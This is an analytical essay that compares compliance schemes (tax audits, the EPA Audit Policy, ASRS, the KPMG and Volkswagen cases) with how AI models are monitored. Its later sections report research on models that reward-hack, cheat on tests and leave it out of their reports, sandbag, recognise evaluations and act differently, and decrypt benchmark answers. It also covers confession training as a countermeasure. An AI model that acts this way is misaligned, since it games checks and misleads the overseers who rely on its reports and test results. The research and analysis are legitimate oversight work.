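Denmark's authority enters the figures from employers and banks on the return before the taxpayer sees it. The taxpayer's confirmation is nearly always accurate, but it tells the authority almost nothing new. Tax self-assessments are most accurate where the authority needs them least, which weakens the argument from ordinary practice. The accuracy of millions of wage declarations shows that people seldom contradict a record they know the authority has. It says little about what they would declare without one. (Logs and tool records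 could supply such a record for an AI model.)

### Misreporting by visibility

American figures show the same divide. The IRS's *Tax Gap Projections for Tax Year 2022* (2024) groups income by how visible it is to the agency.

| Visibility | Examples | Share misreported | Projected tax lost, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial third-party reporting, and the payer withholds tax | Wages | 1% | $9 billion |
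| Substantial third-party reporting, but no withholding | Interest, dividends, pensions | 6% | $22 billion |
| Little or no third-party reporting | Profits of sole proprietors, farm income, rents | 55% | $179 billion |

Partnership profits and capital gains, which third parties partly report, account for another $71 billion. Sole proprietors, who run businesses in their own names, account for $117 billion.

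The gap between 1% and 6% may be due to withholding. An employer sends part of each wage straight to the IRS, so a worker who hides the wage has already paid most of the tax on it. But pensioners and investors differ from wage earners in other ways, so a simple comparison can't isolate the effect of withholding.

These percentages are net. The IRS subtracts overstatements of income from understatements, then divides by what people should have reported. Random errors in both directions would therefore mostly cancel out, as they did when Duflo and colleagues averaged the pollution readings in Gujarat. A net figure of 55% means that the errors heavily favour the taxpayer, but they need not all be deliberate. A plumber who forgets a few cash jobs understates his income just as one who hides them does. GAO's *Tax Fraud* (2026) estimated deliberate fraud at between $116 billion and $304 billion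 a year, a wide range that suggests how hard it is to establish intent even with audit data.

With an audit rate below 1% and no third-party reports, the evasion model predicts that people will declare none of their income, yet on balance they declare 45% of it. Morale is one possible reason. People may also overestimate their chance of an audit, or correctly realise that the chance isn't fixed, since the IRS prefers to audit suspicious returns and a shop that declared no sales would look very suspicious. Third-party reporting seems to explain most of the difference in compliance between wages and cash income, but some combination of these other reasons must explain why anyone declares cash income.

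### What random audits can and can't measure

The IRS chooses most of its audits because something about the return looks wrong. Like the PCAOB's inspections of risky audits, these audits can't show how common the problem is overall, so the IRS also audits a random sample of returns. Statisticians weight each result by the number of returns it represents. The data also help the IRS choose its other audits by showing which features of a return are associated with evasion. The drawback is that random audits burden many honest people.

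Even when returns are chosen at random, auditors can miss some of the unreported income. Wages that an employer has reported are easy to trace, but cash payments may leave no record. The IRS corrects for this with detection controlled estimation, which uses the differences in how much examiners find. As a simplified example, suppose that two examiners get similar random batches of returns, and one finds unreported income in 30% of them while the other finds it in 15%. The second examiner has probably missed at least half of the cases. The method extends this reasoning to estimate what even good examiners miss. The 55% figure is therefore partly the output of a statistical model, which matters most for the least visible income, where misreporting is highest.

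The IRS acknowledges that its projections do not fully cover corporate income tax, income that passes through partnerships and similar entities, foreign and illegal activities, or digital assets. Several of these are obvious places for a well-advised person to hide money, so the published figures probably understate evasion through them.

The figures are also old. All the percentages in the table come from audits of returns for 2014 to 2016, and the 2022 projections mostly assume that people have reported their income the same way since. The IRS's announcement of the projections was therefore misleading when it attributed the growth of the tax gap, the difference between tax owed and tax paid on time, to the economy and "not a change in taxpayer behavior". The method could hardly have detected a change in how honestly people report, because it assumed there wasn't one. An update was due in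 the autumn of 2025, but the 2022 estimate was still the latest in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Update Leaves $606 Billion Estimate as Latest* (2026). In *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*, written after he had left the IRS, Johnson argues that the delay will make it harder to judge the effects of recent staffing changes there.

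Random audits can also deter evasion. If an authority audited only returns that looked suspicious, someone who learned to file normal-looking returns could evade safely. Random audits leave that person with some risk. But in the evasion model, a 1% risk is far too small to keep a calculating person honest, so at the rates tax authorities can afford, random audits are probably more useful for measurement than for deterrence. The Danish letters did change behaviour, but they raised the stated probability of an audit to 50% or 100%, and no authority could audit that share of all taxpayers.

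### Why employers don't help their workers cheat

An employer has a stake in the wages it reports, because it could report a lower wage, pay the rest in cash and share the saved tax with the worker. Enron and its auditor, Andersen, had a similar shared interest.

Kleven, Kreiner and Saez (2015), in *Why Can Modern Governments Tax So Much?*, argue that third-party reports of wages stay accurate because employers and employees in large firms can't easily collude to falsify them. If they could, the reports would be useless. A large firm does complicated work that requires accurate records, and many employees use those records. Any one of them can expose the fraud by revealing the real figures to the government, whether out of anger or by accident. The firm could avoid this risk by not keeping proper records, but then it would be hard to manage.

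A simplified calculation shows why size matters. Suppose that each employee who knows about the fraud has a 1% chance of revealing it in a given year, independently of the others. With $N$ such employees, the chance that at least one of them reveals it is

$$1 - 0.99^N$$

| Employees who know | Chance that at least one reveals it |
|---|---|
| 5 | 5% |
| 50 | 39% |
| 500 | 99% |

This probability can replace $p$ in the evasion model. With a 75% penalty, cheating stops paying once about 85 employees know, and with a 20% penalty, once about 180 do. This works without random audits, as long as the government acts on the information it receives. The argument would also help explain why governments collect a larger share of national income as countries develop, since more people then work for large firms.

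The calculation's weak point is its assumption that the workers act independently. If every worker is paid partly in cash, they all have the same reason to keep quiet, and the hundredth adds much less risk than calculated. The same would be true if they all feared the same boss. Several of Boeing's delegates knew about the alarming simulator test of MCAS, and apparently none of them told the FAA. So it isn't enough for many people to know. They also need different interests, or at least occasional quarrels, and somewhere safe to report.

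### Paper trails in Chile

Value-added tax (VAT) creates third-party reports without relying on whistleblowers. A firm pays the tax on its sales minus the cost of its inputs. Each receipt for a purchase lowers the firm's tax, so it wants one for everything it buys, and the same receipt documents a sale that its supplier has to declare. The buyer gains by overstating the price and the supplier gains by understating it, so they have little to gain from agreeing on a false figure. This incentive is missing at the final sale to a consumer, because a shopper can't deduct the tax on a pair of shoes and so has no reason to ask for a receipt.

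In *No Taxation without Information*, Pomeranz (2015) tested whether this paper trail reduces evasion. Auditors can't find sales without receipts afterwards, so she measured evasion indirectly. In the main experiment, the Chilean tax authority wrote to about 102,000 randomly selected firms, saying it had picked them for analysis and might audit them if it found irregularities. Another 306,605 firms received no letter. If firms were already honest about a type of transaction, the threat of an audit should have little effect on what they declared for it.

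The median VAT payment rose by about 12% among firms that got the letter and took about 15 months to return to the comparison group's level. Among firms that sold both to shoppers and to other firms, the letter raised by 1.33 percentage points the share that declared more sales to shoppers than a year earlier. The increase for sales to other firms was 0.12 points, which could easily have been chance. So firms seem to have been hiding sales to shoppers and declaring most of their sales to other firms.

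The authority also sent about 18,500 firms a letter that appealed to tax morale by praising Chile's high level of compliance and encouraging firms to continue. The letter had no clear effect on the median payment, although slightly more firms declared some VAT instead of none. This is evidence against moral appeals as a policy, but weaker evidence against the idea that morale affects compliance, because a firm that already pays out of conscience has no reason to pay more after receiving such a letter.

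When Pomeranz tested the letters on business owners beforehand, she saw no sign that they read the threatening one as a warning about shop sales in particular, which could have been another explanation for the results. A second experiment looked at the mechanism directly. It involved 5,600 very small firms, mostly rural, whose returns suggested evasion. A random half got several months' notice of an audit. Suppliers to these firms then paid more VAT, but the firms' customers didn't. If rumours of an audit had simply frightened everyone who dealt with the firms, the customers should have responded too. More likely, firms expecting an audit began to insist on receipts, which forced their suppliers to declare the sales.

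The second experiment had a smaller sample than planned because the authority could identify trading partners only through audits, and delays and a large earthquake limited it to auditing about 27% of the firms. However, firms that had received notice were no more or less likely to be audited than the others, so the missing audits probably didn't bias the comparison much.

The results give only limited support to the whistleblower theory. It predicts that large firms evade less, and the threatening letter did have a smaller effect on larger firms. But small firms also make a larger share of their sales to consumers. When Pomeranz allowed for this, the difference shrank by almost two-thirds in her more reliable comparison and was no longer statistically significant. However, she excluded very large firms, where collusion should be hardest according to the theory.

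Chile's VAT was only partly "self-enforcing", as the tax's supporters often describe it. Most firms kept the relevant records in handwritten books, which the authority saw only during an audit. The firms in the second experiment had used the same receipt system for years, but their suppliers declared more only after the firms received notice of an audit. The records deterred evasion only when firms believed that someone might read them. The threatening letters were something of a bluff, since the authority had not increased the number of audits to match. Pomeranz warns that an authority that keeps doing this could lose credibility.

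### Moving the lie

Third-party reports can also shift evasion from one line of a tax return to another. In *Dodging the Taxman*, Paul Carrillo, Dina Pomeranz and Monica Singhal (2017) studied firms in Ecuador that had declared less revenue than third-party records suggested. When the tax authority told the firms about the discrepancy, those that amended their returns raised their declared revenue, often to exactly the figure the authority had given them. But for every extra dollar of revenue, they also declared 96 cents of extra costs.

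Some of those costs may have been genuine, since a firm that hides a sale may also hide the purchases behind it, but it is hard to believe that all of them were. The authority could check revenue against outside records much more easily than it could check costs, and it collected very little extra tax.

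## Leniency for those who report their own faults

The firms in Ecuador amended their tax returns only after the authority had told them what it knew. Authorities also want to hear about offences they haven't discovered, and many are more lenient with people who come forward first. At least one AI developer has tried something similar, rewarding a model for admitting that it broke its instructions.

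### How a discount can preserve deterrence

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, worked out when such an offer makes sense. They added a second option to the gamble in the tax evasion model. An offender can stay silent and face a fine $s$ with probability $p$, or confess and pay a smaller charge $r$ for certain. A risk-neutral offender will confess if

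$$r \le ps$$

If the fine is $100,000 and the chance of detection is 10%, an offender who stays silent pays $10,000 on average. A fine of $10,000, or slightly less, for those who report themselves is therefore enough to bring offenders forward. Offenders still expect to pay about as much as before, so the offer doesn't make the offence more tempting.

But enforcement becomes cheaper. Imagine 1,000 factories, of which 200 have spilled a chemical, and an authority that inspects 10% of the factories at $20,000 each. Without the offer, it makes 100 inspections, catches about 20 offenders and collects $2 million in fines. With the offer, all 200 confess and pay the same $2 million between them. The authority then inspects only 10% of the other 800, which saves $400,000. It also learns about 200 spills instead of 20, and can start cleaning them up.

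In the model, all of those 800 factories are innocent, yet the authority has to keep inspecting them. If it stopped, guilty factories would risk nothing by staying silent and would no longer confess. The table shows what happens to the offer as the chance of detection falls.

| Chance of detection | Highest charge that offenders will accept, if the fine is $100,000 | Fine needed to keep the charge at $10,000 |
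|---|---|---|
| 10% | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| 1% | $1,000 | $1 million |
| 0.1% | $100 | $10 million |
| 0% | Nothing | No fine is large enough |

If the chance of detection is 0.1%, nobody will confess to an authority that still charges self-reporters $10,000. If it cuts that charge to $100, people will confess, but it will deter almost no one. Raising the fine for those who are caught works only until the fine exceeds what the offender owns.

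Kaplow and Shavell give three reasons why people often stay silent in practice. The discount may be too small. People may underestimate the risk of being caught, or not know that they have broken a rule, as when a firm doesn't realise that a chemical it uses is regulated. And some know that their own offence is unusually hard to detect. Any scheme with a single charge has trouble with this last group, because a charge based on the average risk attracts offenders who expected to be caught but not those who have hidden their offences well.

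### The EPA's Audit Policy

The EPA reduces penalties for companies that find and report their own violations of environmental law. Its civil penalties have two parts, one for the seriousness of the violation and one to recover whatever the company saved by not complying. Under its Audit Policy, the EPA waives all of the first part if a company meets nine conditions. One condition is that the company found the violation through a systematic audit or compliance system, and if a company meets only the other eight, the EPA waives 75%. It also won't recommend criminal prosecution of companies that qualify.

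The company has to disclose the violation within 21 days of when any employee had reasonable grounds to suspect it, and must usually correct it within 60 days. It also has to come forward before a regulator would probably have found the violation anyway. The policy excludes repeat violations and those that caused serious actual harm. These exclusions preserve deterrence where it is most important, but they also give companies with the worst violations the least reason to disclose them.

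EPA may still recover the money that a company saved by violating the rules. Suppose a company saved $30,000 and would owe $100,000 if EPA caught it: the $30,000 plus $70,000 for the seriousness of the violation. Disclosure could cost it $30,000, so in Kaplow and Shavell's model it should come forward only if it thinks the chance of detection is at least 30%. If EPA doesn't collect the $30,000, a much smaller chance is enough.

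*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that firms that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves improved both their compliance and their environmental performance. Regulators also shifted enforcement away from these firms. Fewer inspections would turn up fewer violations even if the firms had not changed, so the environmental result is more convincing. An earlier draft (Toffel and Short, 2008) measured environmental performance by counting abnormal events that released toxic pollution, which happen whether or not an inspector is there.

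The draft found strong evidence of improvement at facilities that already had clean records, but none at those with a history of violations. The abstract of the 2011 version doesn't mention this difference, but it is plausible. A company with a competent environmental staff can easily add an audit, whereas a badly run one may disclose a violation and carry on as before. Companies also chose whether to take part, so some of the improvement might have happened anyway.

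### Confidential reports from pilots

Pilots, air traffic controllers and other aviation workers can report safety problems, including their own mistakes, to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). NASA and the FAA started it in April 1976. The FAA funds the system but NASA runs it, which NASA (2017) says assures independence and confidentiality. NASA removes the names of people and companies from the reports.

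Reporters get two kinds of protection. According to the FAA's *Business Rules*, the agency may not use the reports to take enforcement action, except for information about accidents or crimes, which NASA passes on to the authorities. And if the FAA learns of a violation another way, it can waive the penalty for a pilot who had reported it. According to NASA (2021), this waiver covers only inadvertent violations and doesn't apply if the event shows that the pilot isn't competent to fly. He must also have reported the violation within 10 days of when it happened or when he should have become aware of it, and the FAA must not have found him in violation in the previous five years.

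In Kaplow and Shavell's terms, the penalty for confessing is zero. Because a report protects the person who files it from punishment, it is worth filing even if the chance of detection is tiny. The FAA gives up the ability to punish people for what they report, but it probably loses little deterrence, because fines do little to prevent unintentional mistakes.

NBAA (2012), a business aviation association, reported that the system had received its millionth report that March. The system's director, Linda Connell, said it had never broken a reporter's confidentiality in 36 years. She also credited the reports with producing the "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans unnecessary conversation and tasks during critical parts of a flight. This is good evidence that people will report their mistakes if they trust the promise of protection. It doesn't show what share of their mistakes they report, and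 a rise in reports could mean more mistakes or more candour.

### Harms that hospitals miss

Measuring what goes unreported requires finding the events independently. The inspector general of the US health department did this for hospitals, starting with 770 Medicare patients discharged in October 2018, 299 of whom had suffered harm. According to Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025), 154 hospitals later answered questions about 266 of the harms. The hospitals had not captured 49% of these harms in their incident reporting or other surveillance systems, and it was unclear whether they had captured another 16%.

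HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that hospitals should have reported 15 of the 94 harms they captured to federal or state authorities, but reported only 5 of those 15. An earlier HHS OIG review, *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, put the share of harms captured at 14%, but it counted only those captured by incident reporting systems, so comparing the two reports' capture rates doesn't establish that hospitals improved.

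Fear of punishment doesn't seem to be the main reason hospitals miss harm events. Open Minds' *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half Of Patient Harm Events Among Medicare Beneficiaries* reports that staff had not considered 46% of the missed events to be harm. Leniency can't help with those, because a nurse who thinks a drug reaction is a normal part of treatment doesn't see anything to report.

### Confession training

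OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes the closest counterpart for AI, a method from the paper *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* by Joglekar and colleagues. Reinforcement learning, which rewards some answers over others, can teach a model to "hack" the reward, or get a high score without doing what the developer wanted. OpenAI tried to get the model to admit this afterwards.

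After answering, the model is then told to write a confession. The confession lists every explicit and implicit instruction the answer should have followed, analyses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgements. A separate judge model scores the confession only for honesty. This score never affects the reward for the answer, so a model that cheated can keep the reward it got by cheating and also be rewarded for admitting it.

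OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke scheming, reward hacking, failures to follow instructions and invented facts. In one example, the model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It labelled the sentences "(12)" and "(18)" but didn't get the counts right, then admitted in its confession that it had not complied.

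Averaged over the tests, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of all cases. The share of violations that it failed to confess is a different figure, which depends on how often it broke its instructions. That share would be about 9% if the model broke them in half of all cases, and 44% if it did so in a tenth.

For comparison, Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, studied what coding agents disclose in their ordinary end-of-job reports. In each of 20 tasks, one test contradicted the written specification, so no honest solution could pass every test. Three of the five models in the main experiment cheated, in a total of 264 episodes. These models clearly explained the conflict in only 27% of those episodes, although they had recognised it in their reasoning in 95%. They were newer than OpenAI's models and the tasks were different, so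 the results don't measure the effect of confession training, but they show that a model can recognise a problem and still leave it out of its report.

OpenAI found that almost all of its model's missed confessions came from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model hadn't realised that it had made a mistake. This resembles the hospitals' problem, and separating the two rewards doesn't help solve it. The blogger abhishuoza, who partly reproduced the method on a much smaller model, also found that honest confessions depended heavily on the model's ability to check its own work. The model still confessed honestly when instructions pushed it towards dishonesty, but not when it was given an explicit jailbreak, a prompt designed to override its training.

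*Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, a follow-up from OpenAI (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026), compared confessions before and after a newer, somewhat improved round of training, with mixed results. When the model had misbehaved, training generally made it more likely to say that it had broken an instruction. But results seemed to get worse on a test of sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, in which the model had a reason to avoid scoring above 50%. Most of the failures were borderline cases in which the model admitted to submitting wrong answers but didn't explicitly say that it had done so to stay below the threshold. That omission is serious for anyone deciding whether to trust the model, because wrong answers with no stated motive look like ordinary mistakes.

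There is some evidence that honesty learned on small matters carries over to larger ones. In *Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2025), models trained to make factual errors and then admit them became more likely to reveal hidden objectives when questioned, even under pressure to conceal them.

### What the judge has to recognise

The legal scheme depends on the authority's chance of finding an offence without help. In confession training, the judge mainly has to recognise a true confession, which is usually easier than finding the fault unaided. For example, finding every flaw in a long program is hard, but if the model points to the line where it faked a test result, the judge only has to check that line.

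Barak and colleagues argue that honesty can therefore pay even if the judge is fallible. Let $a$ be the chance that the judge accepts a true admission, and $d$ the chance that it sees through a false denial. If both earn the same reward when the judge accepts them, admitting the fault pays better on average when

$$a > 1-d$$

If a judge accepts false denials half the time, it has to accept true admissions more than half the time for honesty to be the better strategy. OpenAI tested this by using a weak judge for both the answers and the confessions. The model learned to fool the judge with its answers, but its confessions became more accurate during training, until it admitted nearly all of its failures.

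That experiment involved counting words, where a failure is easy to demonstrate. Suppose the model had instead tampered with something so subtly that the judge would notice only 1% of the time. To earn more than a denial, an honest explanation would have to convince the judge more than 99% of the time, and a complicated one might not. So confession training needs some chance of detection too, unless the developer rewards an admission more than a denial.

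Raising the reward for admitting faults has its own risk, because models may start reporting faults that don't exist. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied a similar choice outside confession training. Their models judged whether a program was correct. Answering "correct" earned a reward $b$ that nobody checked, while answering "buggy" earned $r$ only if the model supplied an input that made the program fail. If a model can do that with probability $p$, the honest answer on a buggy program earns more on average when $pr > b$. With $p$ at 70%, $r$ has to be at least 1.43 times $b$. No training run with $pr > b$ ended with the model mostly bluffing. But when $pr$ was three times $b$, both of the code models they tested called about half of the correct programs buggy.

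In Kaplow and Shavell's basic model, innocent people never confess, because confessing costs money. An AI model in confession training isn't penalized for confessing and may be rewarded for it, so the judge is the only safeguard against false confessions. False confessions occur even without such training. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct admitted to four traits that nobody had trained into it on 17.5–20% of the relevant questions, whereas two Qwen models did so on 0–2.5%.

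A confession also covers only the questions the developer thought to ask. Barak and colleagues note that a model's written reasoning may reveal problems nobody anticipated, which a confession with a fixed structure can miss.

Confession training differs from the law more in that it doesn't deter bad behaviour. Kaplow and Shavell's offender pays as much on average as he would without leniency for reporting, but the model keeps whatever it gained by cheating. OpenAI presents confessions as a way to monitor models rather than to prevent bad behaviour, so they are closer to the pilots' reports than to the Audit Policy.

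Ozer and Nti tried the legal approach by telling some of the coding agents that a human auditor would review every file change. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 75% of episodes with this warning and 97% without it, but the warning had little effect on the other two models that cheated, and the overall effect was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In a later experiment, they told seven models to follow the specification if a test contradicted it, and said that reporting the conflict was an acceptable outcome. None cheated in any of the 280 episodes.

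## Inspections that the inspected can foresee

A coding agent that expects an auditor to read its work may cheat less, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in Ozer and Nti's experiment. That helps if the aim is to prevent cheating, but it doesn't show how the agent behaves without a warning. A check measures ordinary conduct only if those being checked can't tell when it is happening and can't shape what it measures. Random audits of tax returns meet the first condition, because people file before anyone knows whose return the tax authority will pick. Regulators of auditors, cars and banks have relied on checks that didn't meet one or the other.

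### KPMG and the leaked lists

The PCAOB, which has overseen American auditors since the Enron scandal, keeps secret which audits it will inspect until it notifies the firm. In its 2013 inspections, it found deficiencies in 23 of the 50 KPMG audits it examined. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019), an order whose facts KPMG admitted, the firm tried to improve its inspection results partly by hiring Brian Sweet, a PCAOB official who had worked on inspections of KPMG.

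When Sweet joined KPMG in May 2015, he brought the board's confidential list of the KPMG audits it would inspect that year, the focus of each inspection and the criteria for choosing the audits. He later testified that David Middendorf, a senior partner, told him to remember where his paycheck came from. The list helped partners prepare for inspectors' questions, but KPMG had already locked the files for all but two of the audits.

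The next list came while KPMG could still revise its audit files. On March 28, 2016, Jeffrey Wada, a PCAOB inspections leader angry at missing a promotion, phoned a friend at KPMG and read out the names of 13 clients. KPMG had already issued its opinions on their accounts, but auditors had 45 days after each opinion to assemble the file of evidence behind it. Senior staff went through the files of seven banks and proposed revisions. To hide the purpose, one partner told colleagues that the work covered all 35 banks in an internal monitoring programme.

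The board had often criticised how KPMG audited loan-loss allowances, the sums that banks set aside for loans they may not recover. In 2016 it made no such criticism, and it singled out two of the seven audits as so good that it wanted to know why. After learning of the leak, it inspected audits of ten other banks and found deficiencies in this area in six. If 60% were the normal rate, seven clean results in a row would happen by luck about once in 600 times. (The board doesn't choose audits at random, so the two groups may have differed.)

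In February 2017, Wada passed on a list of 47 audits that were still under way, which Middendorf called "too good not to use". But when Sweet warned one partner about a coming inspection, the partner suspected that the firm had seen confidential information. Her concerns reached KPMG's management, which told the PCAOB. The discovery therefore depended on an insider and some luck, since a more careful warning might not have made her suspicious.

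KPMG paid a $50 million penalty, according to the SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019), and the senior staff involved left the firm. KPMG also cut the time for assembling files from 45 days to two business days. The penalty also covered cheating on internal training exams. The web link to each exam contained the pass mark, and some auditors edited the link to lower it, sometimes passing with less than 25% of answers correct.

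### Cars that recognised the test

Volkswagen could foresee how its cars would be tested from the published procedure for US emissions tests, whereas KPMG needed an informer. According to the violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, the cars' software recognized a test from the position of the steering wheel, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. A car being tested on rollers, for instance, can speed up and slow down for many minutes without anyone turning the wheel. According to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the software turned the emissions controls fully on only during a test. In normal driving, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal standard.

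An independent laboratory following the same procedure would have got the same clean results. The discovery came from outside researchers who also tested cars on the road. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit group, had commissioned West Virginia University to study the emissions of three European diesels, two of them Volkswagens. According to *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, a notice from California's air regulator, CARB, this research led the state and the EPA to investigate. In September 2015, after the two agencies demanded an explanation, Volkswagen admitted what it had done.

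The EPA issued its violation notice on September 18, 2015. It also told carmakers it would add tests to find such software, according to Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen*. Volkswagen pleaded guilty to US charges in 2017 and agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty.

### Banks that calculated their own risk

Some banks produced the figures that regulators relied on, so they didn't need to recognise an inspection. A bank has to fund part of its lending with its shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs the losses when borrowers don't repay. Most banks would rather hold less capital. Under international rules that Germany adopted in 2007, a bank could either apply standard percentages to its loans or, with its supervisor's approval, use its own models to estimate how likely each borrower was to default. A lower estimate let the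 bank hold less capital.

Because German banks moved their loans to the new model-based approach in stages, *The limits of model-based regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) could compare loans to the same firm in the same year, some under the models and some not. Differences between borrowers therefore couldn't explain the results. Banks reported a lower risk of default on the loans under the models, but their estimates for those loans were less accurate. A 2015 version of the paper found that actual default rates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points higher than the models had predicted. If a bank expected 10 of every 1,000 borrowers to default, that gap would mean 15 to 20 defaults.

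Banks understated risk more when they had more to gain from it. Honest mistakes wouldn't explain this pattern, although new models can be wrong by accident, particularly when a financial crisis follows soon after. Behn and colleagues noted in a summary for the Cato Institute that banks also charged higher interest on the loans covered by the models, which suggests that the banks knew these loans were riskier than they had reported.

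Outside measurement exposed this problem too, but only after borrowers had defaulted, and it led to arguments about the rules rather than a scandal. *Model-Based Capital Regulation*, a later review by Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2025), favoured simpler requirements such as a leverage ratio, which sets a bank's capital as a share of its total assets regardless of their risk. A bank can't lower that requirement by understating risk, but the rule also gives it a reason to make riskier loans. In 2017, the committee that writes the international rules compromised by adding a floor that prevents a bank's models from reducing its risk-weighted assets, the total on which its capital requirement is based, below 72.5% of what the standard method gives.

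### How often AI models recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or not, that someone is testing it. Volkswagen's engineers had to program their cars to detect a test, but AI models can learn to do this in training. *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, a 2026 overview, cites Anthropic's finding that evaluation awareness rose steadily during Claude Opus 4.5's reinforcement learning.

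The simplest way to measure whether a model recognises tests is to count how often it writes that it may be in one. Developers publish such findings in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. In Anthropic's automated tests, Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, made about 30% more of these comments than Claude Opus 4.6, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the Mythos Preview card. Anthropic thought the increase came mostly from the model refusing more often and wording its refusals differently. For an earlier model, Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic withheld the full results from scenarios involving blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for crimes because the model so often recognised them as tests, according to a passage quoted by Willison (2025).

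A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning. The 2026 overview suggests that Anthropic may have accidentally made this more common by rewarding or penalising the written reasoning of Mythos and Opus 4.7 during training. That could have taught them to write reasoning that looks good to a monitor.

Anthropic therefore also looks inside the model for signs that it has recognized a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how the company did this for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed each test transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a real choice it made. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts,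 compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. These figures come from artificial test scenarios, so they don't show how often the models treat ordinary use as a test.

They also do not show whether recognising a test made the model behave better or worse. One way to find out is to suppress the internal activity associated with that recognition and see what changes. When Anthropic did this to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, misbehaviour increased in some tests. But cheema found little or no estimate of the effect on behaviour in the Mythos 5.2 card, although that model had the highest score of the four.

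*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes an experiment in which researchers edited a model's written reasoning. The model behaved covertly more often when they removed its reasoning about being tested, and less often when they inserted such reasoning. Both effects were partial, perhaps because the model still recognises the test to some extent after the words are deleted.

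A model that recognises a test can also go looking for the answers. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases in which the model worked out that it was taking BrowseComp, a test of how well models find obscure information on the web, and decrypted the answers. Its results in those cases, like those of the KPMG auditors who edited their pass marks, no longer measured what the test was meant to measure.

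### Does recognising a test improve behaviour?

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2 behaved much as Volkswagen's cars did. Given a task with a tempting shortcut, the model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to its predecessor, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. The task was an obvious trap, and Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming benchmark with exploitable flaws.

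OpenAI found a gap in the opposite direction. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how six models responded to a warning, a restriction or an obstacle during a long task. All six did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's correct objective, or an incorrect one, changed its results substantially in opposite directions. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong objective.

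These findings may be compatible, because peralice's added line both announced the benchmark and hinted at what it measured. KPMG likewise obtained the focus areas of inspections as well as the names of the clients. The OpenAI tests overstated how much unsafe behaviour would occur in real use, which is the safer direction to err. That is only partly reassuring, because if the gap depends on what a model guesses about the test, a model that guesses better could look safer in tests than it is.

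### Why an independent tester doesn't solve this

Suppose that 10% of models are unsafe, and that a model has to pass 20 tests, each of which puts it in a tempting situation. Safe models always pass. Unsafe models misbehave in 20% of such situations, except when they recognise a test, and then they always behave well. If an unsafe model recognises a share $q$ of the tests, independently each time, its chance of passing all 20 is

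$$\left(1-0.2(1-q)\right)^{20}$$

| Share of tests recognised | Unsafe models that pass all 20 | Risk that a model which passes is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 12% | 1.3% |
| 90% | 67% | 6.9% |
| 100% | 100% | 10% |

If models recognise 90% of the tests, about 220 tests provide as much reassurance as 20 unrecognised ones. If they recognise all of them, no number is enough. Adding slight variations on the same scenario may not help much, because a model that recognises one is likely to recognise the rest. Anthropic had this concern about Haiku 4.5, because the test suite consisted of many variants of three scenarios.

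The calculation does not depend on who runs the tests. If the model recognised the tests, an outside evaluator with no stake in the result would get the same misleading passes as the developer. Self-reports have a similar weakness. A model asked whether it breaks rules when nobody is watching can easily recognise the question as a test, and an unsafe model that behaves well in tests may also give the reassuring answer.

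Comparing tests with real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did, is the closest equivalent to measuring a Volkswagen's emissions on the road, and OpenAI has started to track the difference between the two directly. But this works only for situations that arise often enough in real use to be counted. Developers test for blackmail and attempted murder in artificial scenarios because they hope these never happen in real use.

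## How developers use AI models to assess those same models

People would take too long to run a new model through thousands of artificial scenarios, so developers use AI models for much of the work. These models often belong to the same family as the model being tested, and in one case Anthropic used the model itself.

Anthropic describes this work in its system cards. Its February 2026 *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 covers the model's abilities, honesty, resistance to misuse and alignment (whether it has goals its developer didn't intend), and whether it could help someone build weapons. Anthropic ran all the tests except those it credits to outsiders. Internal teams reported on the dangerous capabilities, another internal team criticised their report, and the chief executive and the officer in charge of safety policy decided which safeguards the model needed. Outside experts gave advice,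 but Anthropic made the decision, so this was self-certification by the developer.

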